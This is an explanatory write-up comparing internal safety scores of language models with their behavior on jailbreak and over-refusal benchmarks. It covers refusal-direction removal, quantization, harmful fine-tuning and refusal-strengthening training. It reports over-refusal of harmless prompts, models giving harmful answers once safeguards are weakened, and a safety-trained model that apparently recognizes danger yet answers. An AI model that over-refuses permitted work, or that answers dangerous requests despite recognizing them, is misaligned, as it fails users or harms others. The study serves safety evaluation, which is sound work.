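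The dangerous prompts were 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. The harmless ones were 320 requests with alarming words, 250 from XSTest and 70 from a similar set, OKTest. Prosvirnin and colleagues also had the models answer the prompts, to compare the score with behavior. A small grading model that comes with StrongREJECT rated each answer to a dangerous prompt from 0 to 1, and they used a threshold of 0.5 to classify answers as harmful. They identified refusals by searching the start of each answer for standard phrases.

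| Model | SafetyAUC | Harmful answers | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 6.7% | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 0.976 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | 2.2% | 95.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 4.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% | 38.3% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

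SafetyAUC and the rate of harmful answers put 10 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order. Eight of those 10 pairs include at least one of the two models with the lowest SafetyAUC. Among the other four models, the measures agree on only two of six pairs, and the confidence intervals for SafetyAUC overlap. SafetyAUC can identify a model with badly weakened safeguards, but it doesn't reliably rank the rest.

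### Nearly equal scores, different answers

Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B have almost the same SafetyAUC, yet Gemma's refusal rate on dangerous prompts was 20 percentage points higher. Gemma also refused more than three times as many harmless prompts. The models seem to differ more in how readily they refuse than in how well they separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

Prosvirnin and colleagues also computed the same kind of score for words of compliance, such as "sure" and "step". It was 0.242 for Qwen and 0.662 for Gemma. They attribute Gemma's higher score to polite refusals, which contain many of the same words, rather than to a greater willingness to help with dangerous requests, and they warn against comparing this score between model families.

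The difference in refusals also overstates the difference in harm. Qwen3-8B did not plainly refuse 24.6 percent of the dangerous prompts, but the grader found only 6.7 percent of its answers harmful. Many of the other answers that were not plain refusals were presumably evasive, general or too vague to be useful.

The largest contrast is between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with further safety training. Their SafetyAUCs differ by only 0.003, but the grader labeled Qwen3-4B's answers harmful on 15 prompts and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL's on 108. If the grader is right, the safety-trained model is a clear case of recognizing danger and answering anyway.

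The model without its refusal direction looks like the opposite case, in which the model no longer recognizes danger. Its lists contained about as many safety words for dangerous prompts (18.5 per prompt) as for harmless ones (19.1), compared with 442 and 72 in the original Qwen3-4B. But JADR's list mixes words for danger with words for refusal, such as "cannot" and "apologize". JADR also measures hidden states at the position where Zhao and colleagues found that they mainly reflect refusal. Removing the refusal direction could therefore lower SafetyAUC even if the model still separated harmful from harmless requests at the end of the instruction. Measuring at both positions, with separate lists for danger and refusal, would help show whether the model stopped recognizing danger or only stopped refusing.

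### The grader can be wrong too

Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that the grader may have misjudged the safety-trained model. The model answers every dangerous prompt by stating that the request is illegal and then offering an alternative. The search for refusal phrases missed this pattern, which explains the refusal rate of zero. The grader gives low ratings to plain refusals and may have rated a long, safe alternative as harmful instructions. Yet the paper's conclusion describes the same model as disclosing harmful information, and the two readings can't both explain the same answers.

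The model's training makes the first reading plausible. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained it with a reward that depends on a helpfulness score H:

- An unsafe answer earns H or −10, whichever is lower.
- A refusal earns H or −5, whichever is lower.
- Any other answer earns H.

A safe alternative with a helpfulness score of 2 therefore gets a reward of 2, while a refusal gets at most −5. The developers penalized refusals because, when they rewarded safety alone, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing 96.6 percent of the time.

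Their own tests rank the two models in the opposite order from the StrongREJECT grader. On prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark, the WildGuard classifier rated 64.7 percent of Qwen3-4B's answers safe, compared with 98.1 percent for the safety-trained version. A larger Qwen model, acting as a second judge, put the shares at 47.5 and 86.5 percent. These tests somewhat favor the safety-trained model, because its training prompts came from the same benchmark. They also used different prompts from JADR's, so they don't prove that the StrongREJECT grader was wrong.

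People could settle the matter by reading the 108 answers. If most were safe alternatives, the most striking example of a model recognizing danger but responding unsafely would no longer hold. The smaller difference between Gemma and Qwen3-8B and the evidence from jailbreaks would remain.

### What happens when developers compress a model

Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. This changes the hidden states slightly, so they may want to check that the compressed model is still safe. Prosvirnin and colleagues compared the usual 16-bit weights with 8-bit and 4-bit versions. With 8 bits, SafetyAUC changed by at most 0.011 in any model.

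With 4 bits, the compliance score often changed more than SafetyAUC. They therefore combined the two into a measure called safety headroom:

headroom = SafetyAUC − (compliance score − 0.5).

The table shows how the scores and answers changed when the weights went from 16 to 4 bits. In Qwen3-8B, SafetyAUC fell by 0.006 and the compliance score rose by 0.038, so headroom fell by 0.044.

| Model | SafetyAUC | Change in headroom | Harmful answers | Dangerous prompts refused |
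|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | −0.013 | 2.2% → 2.2% | 95.8% → 96.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | −0.044 | 6.7% → 5.4% | 75.4% → 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | −0.052 | 4.8% → 4.8% | 70.6% → 72.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | −0.088 | 20.4% → 18.8% | 38.3% → 40.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 0.976 → 0.979 | 0.000 | 34.5% → 32.9% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 → 0.679 | +0.073 | 90.4% → 87.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

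These results don't yet support the argument by Prosvirnin and colleagues that internal scores can reveal damage before the rate of harmful answers rises. Headroom fell most in the three ordinary Qwen models, but none of them gave more harmful answers, and all three refused slightly more often. The damage might still show up under jailbreaks, which this test didn't include. Prosvirnin and colleagues also suggest that compression partly undid the removal of the refusal direction in the model that had been altered this way. That model gave about nine fewer harmful answers out of 313, but its refusal rate stayed at zero.

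### Equal refusals after different training

Two models can also give equally safe answers but differ internally. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) produced such pairs from Qwen1.5 models of three sizes. They gave one model in each pair safety training on 1,000 examples. They first trained the other to give harmful answers to the same 1,000 prompts, then gave it the same safety training. Afterwards, both models answered almost none of 320 harmful requests from HarmBench.

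Yang and colleagues then trained both models on the same harmful examples and measured how often they complied with the HarmBench requests. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Model size and earlier training | Before | After 200 harmful examples | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, safety only | 0.2% | 18.5% | 26.7% |
| 0.5B, harmful then safety | 0.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% |
| 4B, safety only | 0.2% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
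| 4B, harmful then safety | 0.0% | 44.8% | 41.0% |
| 7B, safety only | 0.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| 7B, harmful then safety | 0.0% | 47.3% | 51.5% |

After 200 examples, the models with earlier harmful training complied more often at every size. At 7B, though, the 4-point gap was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was more than 7 points in both groups. At 4B, the gap had disappeared by the end.

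DangerLens looks for a difference before this last round of training by applying the Jacobian lens at four points in each model's own answer and taking the 20 highest-scoring words at each middle and later layer. A separate language model, which isn't told which model the words came from, labels each word's role relative to the request. Words for a harmful goal or a means of reaching it count toward the score, but words that name the risk or express a safeguard don't. This separates some meanings that JADR combines in one list.

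Across 800 prompts, the models with earlier harmful training had more of these words, but on average only about 0.07 more per list at 0.5B and 7B, and 0.11 more at 4B. The 4B difference is about one extra word in every nine lists. At 7B, the models with earlier harmful training had fewer of these words for cyberattacks and for hate aimed at particular groups.

The result also depends on the lens. In one training run per size, Yang and colleagues replaced the Jacobian lens with a simpler one that applies the final layer's word scores directly to earlier layers. The difference disappeared in the 0.5B model and shrank by more than half at the other two sizes.

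Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with a request for which the lens returned "phishing" while the model refused. After 200 harmful examples, the model used that word in an unsafe answer. But the word had appeared in only 5 of the 72 lists for that prompt, and they chose the example after seeing the later answer. A model also needs words like "phishing" to explain a danger or warn about it, so their presence isn't a fault in itself.

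The experiment shows that training history can affect a model's hidden states and its response to later training. It doesn't show that the extra words cause the weakness, or that counting them predicts which model will weaken most. Yang and colleagues describe a test of that prediction on 400 separate prompts but report no result. A developer who downloads a model with an unknown history would also have no matching model to compare it with.

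### Using internal and behavioral tests together

An internal measure is most useful when models get similar results on behavioral tests. Before the last round of training, Yang and colleagues' paired models had almost identical HarmBench results, which gave no reason to examine one more closely than the other. A difference in hidden states could be a reason to test one of them with new jailbreaks or further training, but it would not be evidence that the model will fail.

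Internal measures can also help developers choose a remedy. If a model gives a harmful answer and its hidden states show no sign that it recognized the danger, the developer could train it on a wider range of dangerous requests. If the sign is there, the developer could try to make the model refuse more reliably when it appears.

Chua and colleagues tried the second approach. For each harmful prompt, their training method measures the cosine between the hidden states and the two directions, p(harm) and p(refusal), and adds a penalty if either is below a target m:

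penalty = max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refusal)).

Suppose m is 0.3 and a jailbreak leaves the harmfulness cosine at 0.5 but lowers the refusal cosine to 0.1. The penalty is then 0.2, and it disappears only when the refusal cosine reaches 0.3. The method applies similar penalties while the model writes its answer, in case signs of harm appear only then. For harmless prompts, it penalizes positive cosines instead.

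The average success rate of four jailbreaks fell to less than a quarter of its original level in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The training also included written refusals, so the total reduction doesn't show how much came from linking the two directions. Because the training rewards higher cosines directly, the evidence that the method worked comes from the models' answers.

Prosvirnin and colleagues propose a similar division of work for JADR. It needs no written answers, so developers could use it to screen compressed or retrained versions of a model they already trust. A version that passes should then go on to red-teaming. They set no minimum SafetyAUC that counts as safe for every model, and they state that passing the screen "is not a safety certification".
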